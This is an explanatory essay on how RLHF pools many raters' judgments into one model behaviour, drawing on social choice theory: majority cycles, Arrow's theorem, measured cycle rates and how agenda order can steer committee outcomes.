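# Aggregating many raters' judgments one step at a time, and whether the resulting model behaviour is coherent

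## How raters' judgments reach a model, and what coherence means

A large language model is a program that generates text, and the companies that build these models adjust them using many people's judgments. A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs, or a model standing in for a person. Raters disagree, often when nobody is plainly wrong, so any method that learns from them has to turn many views into one behaviour. Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, describes many cases in which reasonable individuals reach an unreasonable decision as a group. Whether this also happens with language models depends a good deal on what the raters judge and when someone combines their judgments.

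### Text, one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

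Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. So the model produces an answer one token at a time, and the likeliest first token can differ from the first token of the likeliest complete answer, even with only one rater's judgments. Suppose a toy model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", two continuations are equally likely, while after "No", one continuation has a probability of 90%. The likeliest opening is "Yes", but the likeliest complete answer starts with "No" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30).

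Companies first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This gives the model fluency and a lot of knowledge, but does not make it a good assistant. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, along with fragments of search-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

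### From raters' choices to a reward

Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The classic version was used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate those answers. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 paired comparisons, so ranking produces many comparisons quickly.

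OpenAI then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The last training stage needed no human labels. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The score depends on the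 prompt and the answer but not on the rater. If one rater picked A and another picked B, the model pools both choices and treats the disagreement as noise around a single underlying quality.

The reinforcement learning stage maximises the average reward model score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty guards against over-optimisation: the reward model only approximates what raters want, so optimising its score too hard produces answers that score well but are not good.

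Developers vary all parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process, with developers continually updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. After the first stage of training, labs now combine RLHF with imitation of good answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Raters' disagreements enter training mainly through the preference data.

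### Majority rule, and how seldom anyone holds a vote

When several raters have judged the same output, developers combine their judgments before fitting the reward model, for instance by majority rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as an aggregation step. Little else in the pipeline resembles an election. An aggregation rule is any method that takes a profile, the full list of what each rater prefers or believes, and returns one collective judgment. The most familiar is majority voting, which chooses between two options by selecting the one with more than half of the votes.

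Majority rule discards the margin, so votes of three to two and five to none produce the same label. A developer who wants to keep the margin can record "60% prefer A" instead of "A". Coyne thinks the right choice depends on why the raters are consulted. If they supply evidence about an objective fact, a bare majority may be defensible, because errors tend to be outvoted when there are many judges and each is more often right than wrong. If they supply evidence about what a community thinks, the label should record the split. Raters might also be a representative group with some authority to decide, in which case those outvoted need not be mistaken. Majority rule is then the default way to settle disagreements, though Coyne thinks it needs further moral argument.

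Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists several ways to extend majority rule to three or more options. Plurality voting counts only first choices. The Borda count gives an option a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Condorcet methods compare every pair of options by majority vote and look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others, though there may not be one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules pick three different winners.

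Often only one person rates each item, so there is no majority to take. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's ratings, assigns one participant to each conversation. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts judging each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention decides the experts' "majority" on about half of the items. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other more often, 72.6% of the time, though on different tasks.

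*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how RLHF differs from a textbook election. In an election, voters rank a short, fixed list of candidates to choose a winner. In RLHF, each rater sees a few items from an unlimited supply, each item reaches only a few raters, and the result is a function that has to score text nobody has rated. Most of the aggregation happens as that function is fitted, and no one chose the rule for it. Conitzer and colleagues call this "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

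### Four ways to combine judgments

Raters "voting on what the model does" can refer to four quite different set-ups. In the example used here, a user asks whether to confront a colleague who keeps taking credit for her work, and three raters disagree about whether she should.

The most literal set-up is a live vote. At each step (a token, a reasoning step or a turn of the conversation), the raters vote on what comes next, the winner is added to the text, and the next vote starts from there. The three raters might choose "You", then "should", and then vote on the third token without ever having compared two complete pieces of advice. People could not do this for several hundred tokens, so models have to vote in their place. Live votes are rare outside experiments, and none of the standard training recipes Lambert covers includes one.

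Raters can also label single steps beforehand, and developers can pool the labels into a training signal, as they do for process reward models. A rater marks each step of a written solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the reward model learns to predict the mark from the problem and the steps so far. Lambert notes that the mark concerns whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether it is on the right path. Raters can similarly compare replies at every turn of a conversation, which traditionally continues from the chosen reply. If they first choose a reply that asks the user what her manager knows, every later comparison is about a conversation in which she has answered that question. Live votes and pooled step labels are both forms of step-by-step aggregation, which combines judgments separately at each step, with the earlier results fixed.

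Standard training pools labels on whole answers. Raters compare two finished pieces of advice, and the reward model gives each piece one score. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the same routine of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to the pooled judgments, and optimising against its score. Raters don't judge individual tokens, even though the model writes token by token and the learning algorithm shifts the probabilities of tokens. An answer is a whole relative to its tokens but only one step of a long conversation, so the same labels can amount to whole-outcome aggregation at the scale of an answer and step-by-step aggregation at the scale of a conversation.

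The remaining set-up models each rater separately and combines their predicted judgments of complete outcomes. Conitzer and colleagues sketch one version, in which the system generates many candidate answers, predicts how each rater in a representative sample would score each answer, applies a voting rule to the predictions and returns the winner.

Blair and Larson (2025) built another in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, and it shows how easily these set-ups can be confused. They represent each person by a language model and treat every token as a public decision, but their first method combines people's preferences over complete statements, before any token is chosen. It considers all the statements the system could produce and finds the lottery over them that maximises the product of the people's expected utilities, a standard compromise between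 total benefit and fairness. The chance of a token is then the share of the lottery's remaining probability that lies on statements continuing with that token. Blair and Larson prove that sampling tokens one at a time in this way reproduces the lottery exactly.

The drawback is that the set of complete statements can become too large to search in full. Their test case, with three options at each of four steps, has 81 complete statements, but ten options at each of twenty steps would make 10^20. To find a single statement, they therefore search only part of the tree, looking for the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. In their experiments, this search produced statements that satisfied that person more than the baselines' statements did. The baselines included the Habermas Machine, a system that writes complete statements and then puts them to a vote.

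### Five senses of coherence

"Coherent" can mean at least five things when the word describes an assistant's behaviour. Each is easiest to see in a failure.

1. Its rankings contain no cycles. Failure: in paired tests the assistant picks a blunt reply over a tactful one, the tactful one over a refusal, and the refusal over the blunt one.
2. Its commitments do not contradict each other. Failure: it states that nobody with a nut allergy should eat marzipan and that the user has a nut allergy, then suggests marzipan for dessert.
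3. The order of the questions makes no difference. Failure: a user who settles the dates before the destination gets a week in Lisbon, and a user with the same wishes who settles the destination first gets a week in Oslo.
4. It does not deliver a verdict that every rater rejects. Failure: it produces a cover letter that all the raters rank below another letter it could have produced.
5. It carries out later the plans it makes now. Failure: as a tutor, it sets out to hold back the solution until the student has tried three times, then gives it away after the first try, although nothing unexpected has happened.

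These conditions are largely independent. An assistant that refuses every request has no cycles, contradicts nothing and keeps to its plan, but it fails the fourth condition if all raters would have preferred some help. In Dai and Fleisig's version of that condition for reward models, if every rater values one answer above another by more than some margin, the model should score the first answer higher by more than that margin, even for answers that no rater has seen.

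Fluent text can fail all five. Text is fluent when each token is likely given the ones before it, and the product of those probabilities doesn't compare one conversation with another. A reader might notice the marzipan, but a cycle shows up only across several paired tests, and dependence on order shows up only when someone asks the same things again in a different order. Detecting the fourth failure would require the raters' own rankings, which no user has.

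Incoherent behaviour can also come from inconsistency within a single rater's judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, in PRISM and in a second dataset, PluriHarms, and counts a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. Such gaps are routine for the typical rater, not just for a few careless ones. Because an assistant may have learned from inconsistent raters, its contradictions are weak evidence of bad aggregation.

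Conitzer and colleagues worry that feedback from diverse people may be inconsistent and may make the system's behaviour inconsistent too. They cite majority cycles and sets of majority verdicts that contradict one another, and add that social choice theory also has tools for preventing both. Their position paper reports no experiment in which a trained model goes wrong in this way. A clean test has to begin with raters who are each perfectly coherent. The questions are then whether combining their judgments one step at a time keeps the resulting behaviour coherent in these five senses, and whether judging complete outcomes would do better. The answers may well differ between raters who want different things and raters who want the same thing but sometimes judge wrongly.

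## Majority cycles among raters

Suppose a model has written three answers for the user whose colleague keeps taking credit for her work. One tells her to raise it with the colleague (Talk), another to tell her manager (Report), and the third to keep a record for now (Wait). Three raters rank the answers.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Talk | Report | Wait |
| Ben | Report | Wait | Talk |
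| Chloe | Wait | Talk | Report |

Ana and Chloe prefer Talk to Report, Ana and Ben prefer Report to Wait, and Ben and Chloe prefer Wait to Talk. These two-to-one preferences form a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Each rater has an ordinary ranking from best to worst, and the cycle appears only when someone adds up the votes. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever answer a developer picks, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

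### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is little room to improve on majority voting by choosing another rule. No rule that turns raters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all five of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A way out that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible profile | Use majority rule only where raters' preferences have a suitable structure |
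| Collective ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, with no cycles | Keep plain majority rule and live with the cycles |
| Unanimity | If every rater prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y | Impose a fixed ranking whatever the raters think |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how raters order X and Y | Use the Borda count, ranked pairs or the Kemeny rule |
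| No dictator | No single rater's preferences always prevail | Follow one rater |

The proof relies on Condorcet's example. A group of raters is decisive if the collective ranking puts X above Y whenever everyone in the group does. By unanimity, all the raters together are decisive. Any decisive group can be split in two, with one part given Ana's ranking, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the group Chloe's. The whole group prefers Report to Wait, so the collective ranking must too. If it also puts Report above Talk, Ben's part has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, Talk is at least level with Report and therefore above Wait, so Ana's part has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair, and the other conditions make it decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one rater, who is a dictator. *The Non-Orientable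 Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) recounts that D'Antoni showed, for strict rankings, that Arrow's theorem formally generalises Condorcet's paradox, and that Livson and Prokopenko showed this in full.

Using scores also avoids the problem, because the theorem only covers rankings. If raters mark each answer out of ten, the average marks always give a consistent order, and the order of two answers depends only on their own marks. But averaging assumes that Ana's seven means the same as Ben's seven. RLHF data mostly consist of comparisons, which don't contain that information.

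### How often random rankings cycle

Arrow's theorem shows that aggregation can fail, but not how often. For three raters and three answers, we can count the majority cycles. Each rater can hold any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle has three majorities that each need at least two votes, so it needs at least six votes in total. A rater with a consistent ranking can supply at most two of them, so every rater must supply exactly two. The cycle that Ana, Ben and Chloe produce therefore occurs only when the three raters hold those three rankings, one each. There are six ways to assign the rankings, and six more for the cycle in the opposite direction, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

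With many raters and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 8.8%. Talk has an even chance of beating Report and the same chance of beating Wait, but a rater who ranks Talk first votes for it in both contests. The correlation between a rater's two votes is 1/3, so by the normal approximation Talk wins both contests with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. The other two answers have the same chance, which leaves an 8.8% chance that no answer beats both others.

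These figures depend on the assumption about the rankings. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives a limit of 1/16, or 6.25%, if every possible tally of the six rankings is equally likely instead. The number of options matters much more. In simulations with 25 voters and equally likely rankings, the share of profiles with no Condorcet winner rises from 8.4% for three options to 24.2% for five and 47.5% for ten.

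The case of many options is of most interest because a language model can generate any number of answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with n answers and at least three raters, the chance of a cycle among the answers is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The basic version of the result assumes that each rater independently draws a strict ranking, with all rankings equally likely.

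For three raters, this can be shown by dividing the answers into separate groups of three. Each group is cyclic with probability 1/18 (the 12 in 216 from above), independently of the others, so the chance that none is cyclic is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. With thirty answers, which make ten groups, the chance of a cycle is at least 44%. With 300 answers it is at least 99.7%. The true chances are a good deal higher, because these bounds leave out most of the possible trios. Even ten answers contain 120 trios, of which 6.7 are cyclic on average.

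### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues use the Luce model to relax the unrealistic assumption that every ranking is equally likely. Each answer has a weight, and a rater fills first place by a random draw in which heavier answers are more likely to be chosen, then fills second place the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. The same form of bound holds as long as all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, though c₁ and c₂ now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

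This is still a restrictive picture of disagreement. All the raters draw from the same weights, so their disagreement is noise around a shared order rather than a difference in values. In the Luce model, a heavier answer beats a lighter one more than half the time. For any fixed set of answers with different weights, a large enough panel would therefore recover the order of the weights, and cycles would disappear. Cycles become nearly certain in the theorem because the panel stays the same size while the number of answers grows within the same range of quality, leaving many almost tied. RLHF somewhat resembles this, with few raters per item and a virtually unlimited number of similar answers. But a cycle among near-ties is much less worrying than one in which two thirds of a large population back each step.

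A cycle does no harm when choosing a single answer if a Condorcet winner exists. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle and the fourth is the Condorcet winner, beating each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. They show that the chance of a Condorcet winner existing also shrinks towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows, but slowly. With three raters it falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers cuts it to about a tenth.

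### Preferences along a line

Real preferences have structure, and some kinds of structure rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along one line, the same for everyone, and each rater has a favourite point on it and likes the options less and less as they move away from that point in either direction. Replies that differ only in bluntness might be like this. One rater likes them gentle and another likes them harsh, but nobody who likes them harsh prefers the gentlest reply to a middling one.

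An example with five raters shows why this prevents cycles. If the raters are lined up by their favourite reply, from gentlest to bluntest, the middle rater's favourite beats any gentler reply. She votes for it, and so do the two raters on the blunter side, because the gentler reply is even further from what they want, which makes three votes out of five. The same argument applies to any blunter reply, so her favourite is a Condorcet winner. The argument also works for any three of the replies taken alone, so no three can form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that any longer cycle would have to contain a cycle of three. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that an even number of voters can produce ties, but there is always at least a weak winner, meaning an option that no other option beats.

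No ordering of the three answers along a line makes Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's preferences all single-peaked. A rater with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, but each of these answers is some rater's last choice. If the line runs from Wait through Talk to Report, Ben is the exception because he ranks Talk last. He thinks, not unreasonably, that the user should either go to her manager or keep quiet, and that a private word would only warn the colleague.

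Raters seem likely to hold views like Ben's whenever answers differ in several respects at once, such as caution, warmth and length. Black's guarantee then no longer applies, though cycles do not necessarily become common. In simulations with 201 voters and five candidates scattered over two or four dimensions, cycles occur 2% of the time or less.

### Elections, polls and surveys

Cycles are rare in real elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in three large collections of ranked ballots and found them in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. Of the 1,936 elections, 16 (less than 1%) had no Condorcet winner.

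The same paper also analyses 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, of which only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. These polls are much smaller, and those with a winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others have no winner because of a tie, which is more likely with few voters. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted actual cycles in an earlier batch of polls and found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

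The frequency of cycles also depends on what is being ranked. In the large collection of real-world rankings described in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the profiles have a clear Condorcet winner and another 8% have a weak one. For rankings of cities, only 37% have a clear winner and 28% a weak one, so about a third have neither. By contrast, in three-way contests built from the American National Election Studies, in which respondents rated politicians, cycles appeared 0.4% of the time.

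An older tally of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to write up a paradox than its absence. The newer collections are better evidence because they include whole sets of elections, whether or not a paradox occurred. They suggest that cycles are rare when thousands of people choose among a few candidates, many of whom stand somewhere between left and right. A handful of raters choosing among many sampled answers is more like the small online polls than like these elections.

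### People judging the same AI outputs

The most direct measurement on AI outputs uses images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers rank four AI-generated designs for each prompt. The designers ranked them on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. Depending on the criterion, a panel's majorities formed a cycle on 5 to 12 of the 80 prompts (6% to 15%). Five people ranking at random would produce a cycle on 21%. For overall preference, the question closest to ordinary RLHF, both panels reached 15%, which 80 prompts are too few to distinguish from 21%. However, the designers' rankings agreed with one another more than chance would explain, so they were not ranking at random.

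Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to other data by repeatedly drawing five raters and four items. Cycles appeared in 6.0% of draws for photo-style AI images, 10.7% for types of sushi and 14.6% for films. They conclude that their designers share a weak common order with individual noise on top, and that the low cycle rates rule out factions. The second conclusion is too strong, because a low rate is also consistent with two camps that hold exactly opposite rankings. The larger camp then wins every contest, so no cycle can occur.

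For text, the evidence is less direct. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Researchers pool these votes across prompts and visitors, and treat the models as the options. Among the models selected in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats each of the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

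In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) ran a finer test on Arena votes. If each model had a single underlying score, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the log-odds of winning would sum to zero around any loop of models. Xing used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models to measure how much of the variation in log-odds breaks this pattern. The share was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008).

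That result shows only that the log-odds do not add up, which is weaker than a majority cycle. If A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 60% and A beats C with 55%, the log-odds do not add up, but the majorities are consistent. Xing also points out that pooling votes over different prompts and people can create such a pattern by itself. The Arena votes are therefore weak evidence of how often majorities would cycle if several people all ranked the same text answers. The designers' 6% to 15% is a better guide, although it comes from pictures, with only four per prompt.

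Cycles are much easier to find when the "voters" measure different things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures for language models, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as the voters. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at least one set of three measures produces a cycle among three of the models. This criterion is lenient, since a single cycle is enough to count a subject. Still, a fast model, an accurate model and a concise model can easily form a cycle, and raters who each care about a different quality could produce one too.

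### What follows from a cycle

When the top answers form a cycle, majority preference does not identify a best one. Whatever answer the system returns, a majority would vote to replace it with another, and the same is true of each replacement. Whoever controls the order of the votes can exploit this to influence the result. No scoring of the answers can agree with all the majorities, because each answer in the cycle would have to score higher than itself.

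Rational raters can produce a majority cycle, and some answers can still be better than others. If all three raters also prefer Talk, Report and Wait to an insulting reply, the insulting reply still ranks last. Well-defined rules also exist for ranking the options inside a cycle. A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, is a good test of these rules because it is one of the two American elections in Todd and Volić's collection that had no Condorcet winner. Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299.

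The ranked pairs rule goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts Resnick over Manigo, then Hutchinson over Resnick. Manigo over Hutchinson would complete a cycle, so the rule drops it. The final ranking is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a voter orders a pair the other way. This amounts to overriding the set of majorities with the smallest total margin. Here the best ranking overrides only the 46-vote majority, so the result is the same. Longer lists take much more computation to search, as ten options already have more than 3.6 million rankings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where models rank one another's answers, the Kemeny rule matched human rankings more closely and consistently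 than the other voting rules tested.

Neither rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition, so the winner can depend on whether a losing candidate stands. In Oakland, Hutchinson won but would have lost to Manigo by 46 votes if Resnick had not stood. For a language model, a losing answer that happened to be in the sample can likewise change which answer wins.

Neither rule can settle the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, because all three margins are equal. Three rankings tie under the Kemeny rule, and a rule that treats all raters alike and all answers alike cannot choose among them. It can only break the tie arbitrarily or pick at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a principled way to pick at random, called the maximal lottery. It sets the probabilities so that no other lottery over the answers would beat it on average in a majority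 comparison. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. For the three raters, it gives each answer a one-in-three chance. For Oakland, it would give Hutchinson 62%, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, even though ranked pairs puts Resnick second.

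## How the order of votes decides the result

A majority cycle leaves no obvious winner, but a committee can still reach a decision by voting on two options at a time. Under the amendment procedure, the committee holds a majority vote between two options, then between the winner and the next option, and so on until it has voted on every option. The agenda is the choice of which options come to a vote and in what order, and the chair usually sets it. With Ana, Ben and Chloe voting, the chair can use the agenda to make any option win.

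| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report against Wait | Report | Report against Talk | Talk |
| Wait against Talk | Wait | Wait against Report | Report |
| Talk against Report | Talk | Talk against Wait | Wait |

In every row of the table, two of the three raters support the winner, and each rater's ranking stays the same across rows. The chair can make the answer they want win by introducing it last.

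With more options, the chair's power depends on chains of majority wins. The top cycle is the smallest set of options that all beat everything outside the set. If people vote for the option they prefer in each pair, the chair can make any member of the top cycle win, but no other option. Suppose X beats A, A beats B and B beats C. To make X win, the chair starts with C against B, then brings in A and finally X. A Condorcet winner is the only member of the top cycle, so it wins in every order.

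### McKelvey's theorem

With three fixed answers, a chair has three results to choose from. When options can vary continuously in several respects, the chair's choice can be almost unlimited. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have an ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefer options closer to it. If every option loses to some other option by majority vote, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

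Suppose the three raters now judge replies by formality and length, on scales that put Ana's ideal reply at (0, 0). Ben wants a more formal reply, at (10, 0), and Chloe wants a longer one, at (0, 10). The current reply is at (3, 3), and the chair proposes four replacements in turn.

| Reply | Distance from Ana's ideal | From Ben's | From Chloe's | Who prefers it to the reply above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
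| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Ben, Chloe |
| (−5, 6) | 7.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | Ana, Chloe |
| (3, 14) | 14.3 | 15.7 | 5.0 | Ben, Chloe |
| (3, −13) | 13.3 | 14.8 | 23.2 | Ana, Ben |

Each replacement passes by two votes to one, yet all three raters like the last reply less than the first. The chair finds each proposal by reflecting the current reply across the line through two raters' ideal points. The reflected point is exactly as far from both ideal points as the current reply, so moving it slightly towards the line makes it better for both raters, however bad it is for the third. By choosing a different pair each time, the chair can move the reply outwards without limit.

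*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxes the assumption that voters rank options by distance. It requires only that a continuous utility function can represent each voter's preferences and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any point to almost any other, and an agenda can end at a point that every voter likes less than some alternative. The exceptions are rare symmetrical arrangements, such as one voter in the middle and the others in opposite pairs around her.

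The theorem proves that a suitable agenda exists. To use it, a chair must know what the voters want and be able to make as many proposals as the chain requires, and the voters must vote on each proposal without considering where the sequence is leading.

### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control in a large flying club they belonged to, which was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly (Plott and Levine, 1978, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*). In *Dimensions of Parallelism*, Plott (1986) recalled that only one member knew that the agenda was designed to produce that member's favourite fleet. The theory behind it was untested, and its designers knew little about the other members' preferences.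 The club followed the agenda and chose the intended fleet.

The club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so Levine and Plott tested the agenda's influence in several series of laboratory experiments, reported in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975). They gave subjects preferences similar to those some club members had reported in a questionnaire after the decision, but adjusted them to make the result somewhat harder to control through the agenda. Subjects voted on letters of the alphabet rather than aircraft, and each knew privately how much money each letter would earn them. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the researchers changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the groups' choices changed.

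This is good evidence that agendas can control decisions, since preferences could not have caused the difference. It is less certain that the agenda decided the club's vote. As Plott pointed out, that inference assumes that the club's members had preferences like those in the laboratory and turned them into votes the way the subjects did. Plott and Levine claimed only that agendas control decisions "within a range of circumstances", and they did not know the limits of that range.

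*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a later experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, in which committees voted on a known series of separate proposals. Some chairs could choose the order, and did so in their own favour. Members still traded votes, forming coalitions that favoured the early proposals. They did little to punish the chairs, who returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

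### Voting with foresight

A sincere voter chooses whichever of the two current options she prefers, while a sophisticated voter considers the final result each choice would lead to. Horan, in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, defines an agenda as a tree in which every fork is a majority vote and every branch ends in one option. The tree makes it easier for sophisticated voters to work out their choices, because they can reason from the final results back to the first vote.

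In the first order in the table, the first vote is between Report and Wait, and the second is between the winner and Talk. Nothing follows the second vote, so everyone votes sincerely there. Talk would beat Report but lose to Wait, so the first vote decides whether the final result is Talk or Wait. Ben likes Report best, but he votes for Wait because Report would lose to Talk, his last choice. Chloe also votes for Wait, so Wait is the result. With the same order, sincere voting in both votes gave Talk.

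The order still matters, but coming last is now a handicap. Horan proves that an agenda of this kind always contains one option that sophisticated voters choose only if it is the Condorcet winner. Among three options in a cycle, the one that beats the last to enter wins, so a chair who wants Talk brings in Report last. Many legislatures instead consider one option at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. This procedure has two handicapped options, and in a three-way cycle sophisticated voters adopt whichever option comes up first. No agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike, even if it gives every voter the same power.

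Foresight limits the chair more when there are four options. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) give an example that applies equally well to raters and drafts. The chair ranks the options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the current draft is Z.

| Rater | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
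| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

When the raters vote sincerely, the chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes. All three raters rank W below Z, the option they started with.

Suppose instead that the raters are sophisticated and the chair has to announce the proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues cite a 1984 result by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, who showed that under such a fixed agenda the chair can obtain only options that the starting option doesn't cover. One option covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and everything that beats the first also beats the second. Here Z covers W, because Z beats W and the only draft that beats Z, namely Y, also beats W. The best the chair can get is X, by proposing X first and Y second. Voters accept X because Z would lose to Y if they kept it.

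Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure when voters are sophisticated, meaning strategic. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Structure of the Banks set*, note that these options all belong to the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers, and sometimes make up only part of it. These limits apply to the amendment procedure, but Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, point out that Congress often uses other types of agenda, which have more influence even over strategic voters.

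The limits also depend on the chair having to commit to the proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, with three rounds in the example. In the final round, the chair offers the draft it likes best among those that can pass, which is Y if Z is current, X if Y is current, and W if X is current. Each additional round moves the result one step further along the sequence Z, Y, X, W. In the first round, if the raters accept Y, the remaining two rounds end in W, and if they reject it, those rounds end in X. Raters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y. The raters end up with W, although they all foresee this and would all rather have kept Z.

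This result holds generally when everyone has strict preferences and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options. The chair then always gets their favourite option if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. If this condition fails, the chair misses out from at least some starting points. The condition almost always holds in standard spatial models with three or more dimensions. A chair has much less power when negotiations have no deadline.

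### Why real committees look stable

Legislatures do not usually wander from one extreme policy to another. One explanation is that their majority preferences often contain no cycle to exploit. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) call it a familiar lesson that under fairly natural political conditions a Condorcet winner exists and prevails whatever the agenda. Consistent with this, nearly all the elections that Todd and Volić collected had a Condorcet winner.

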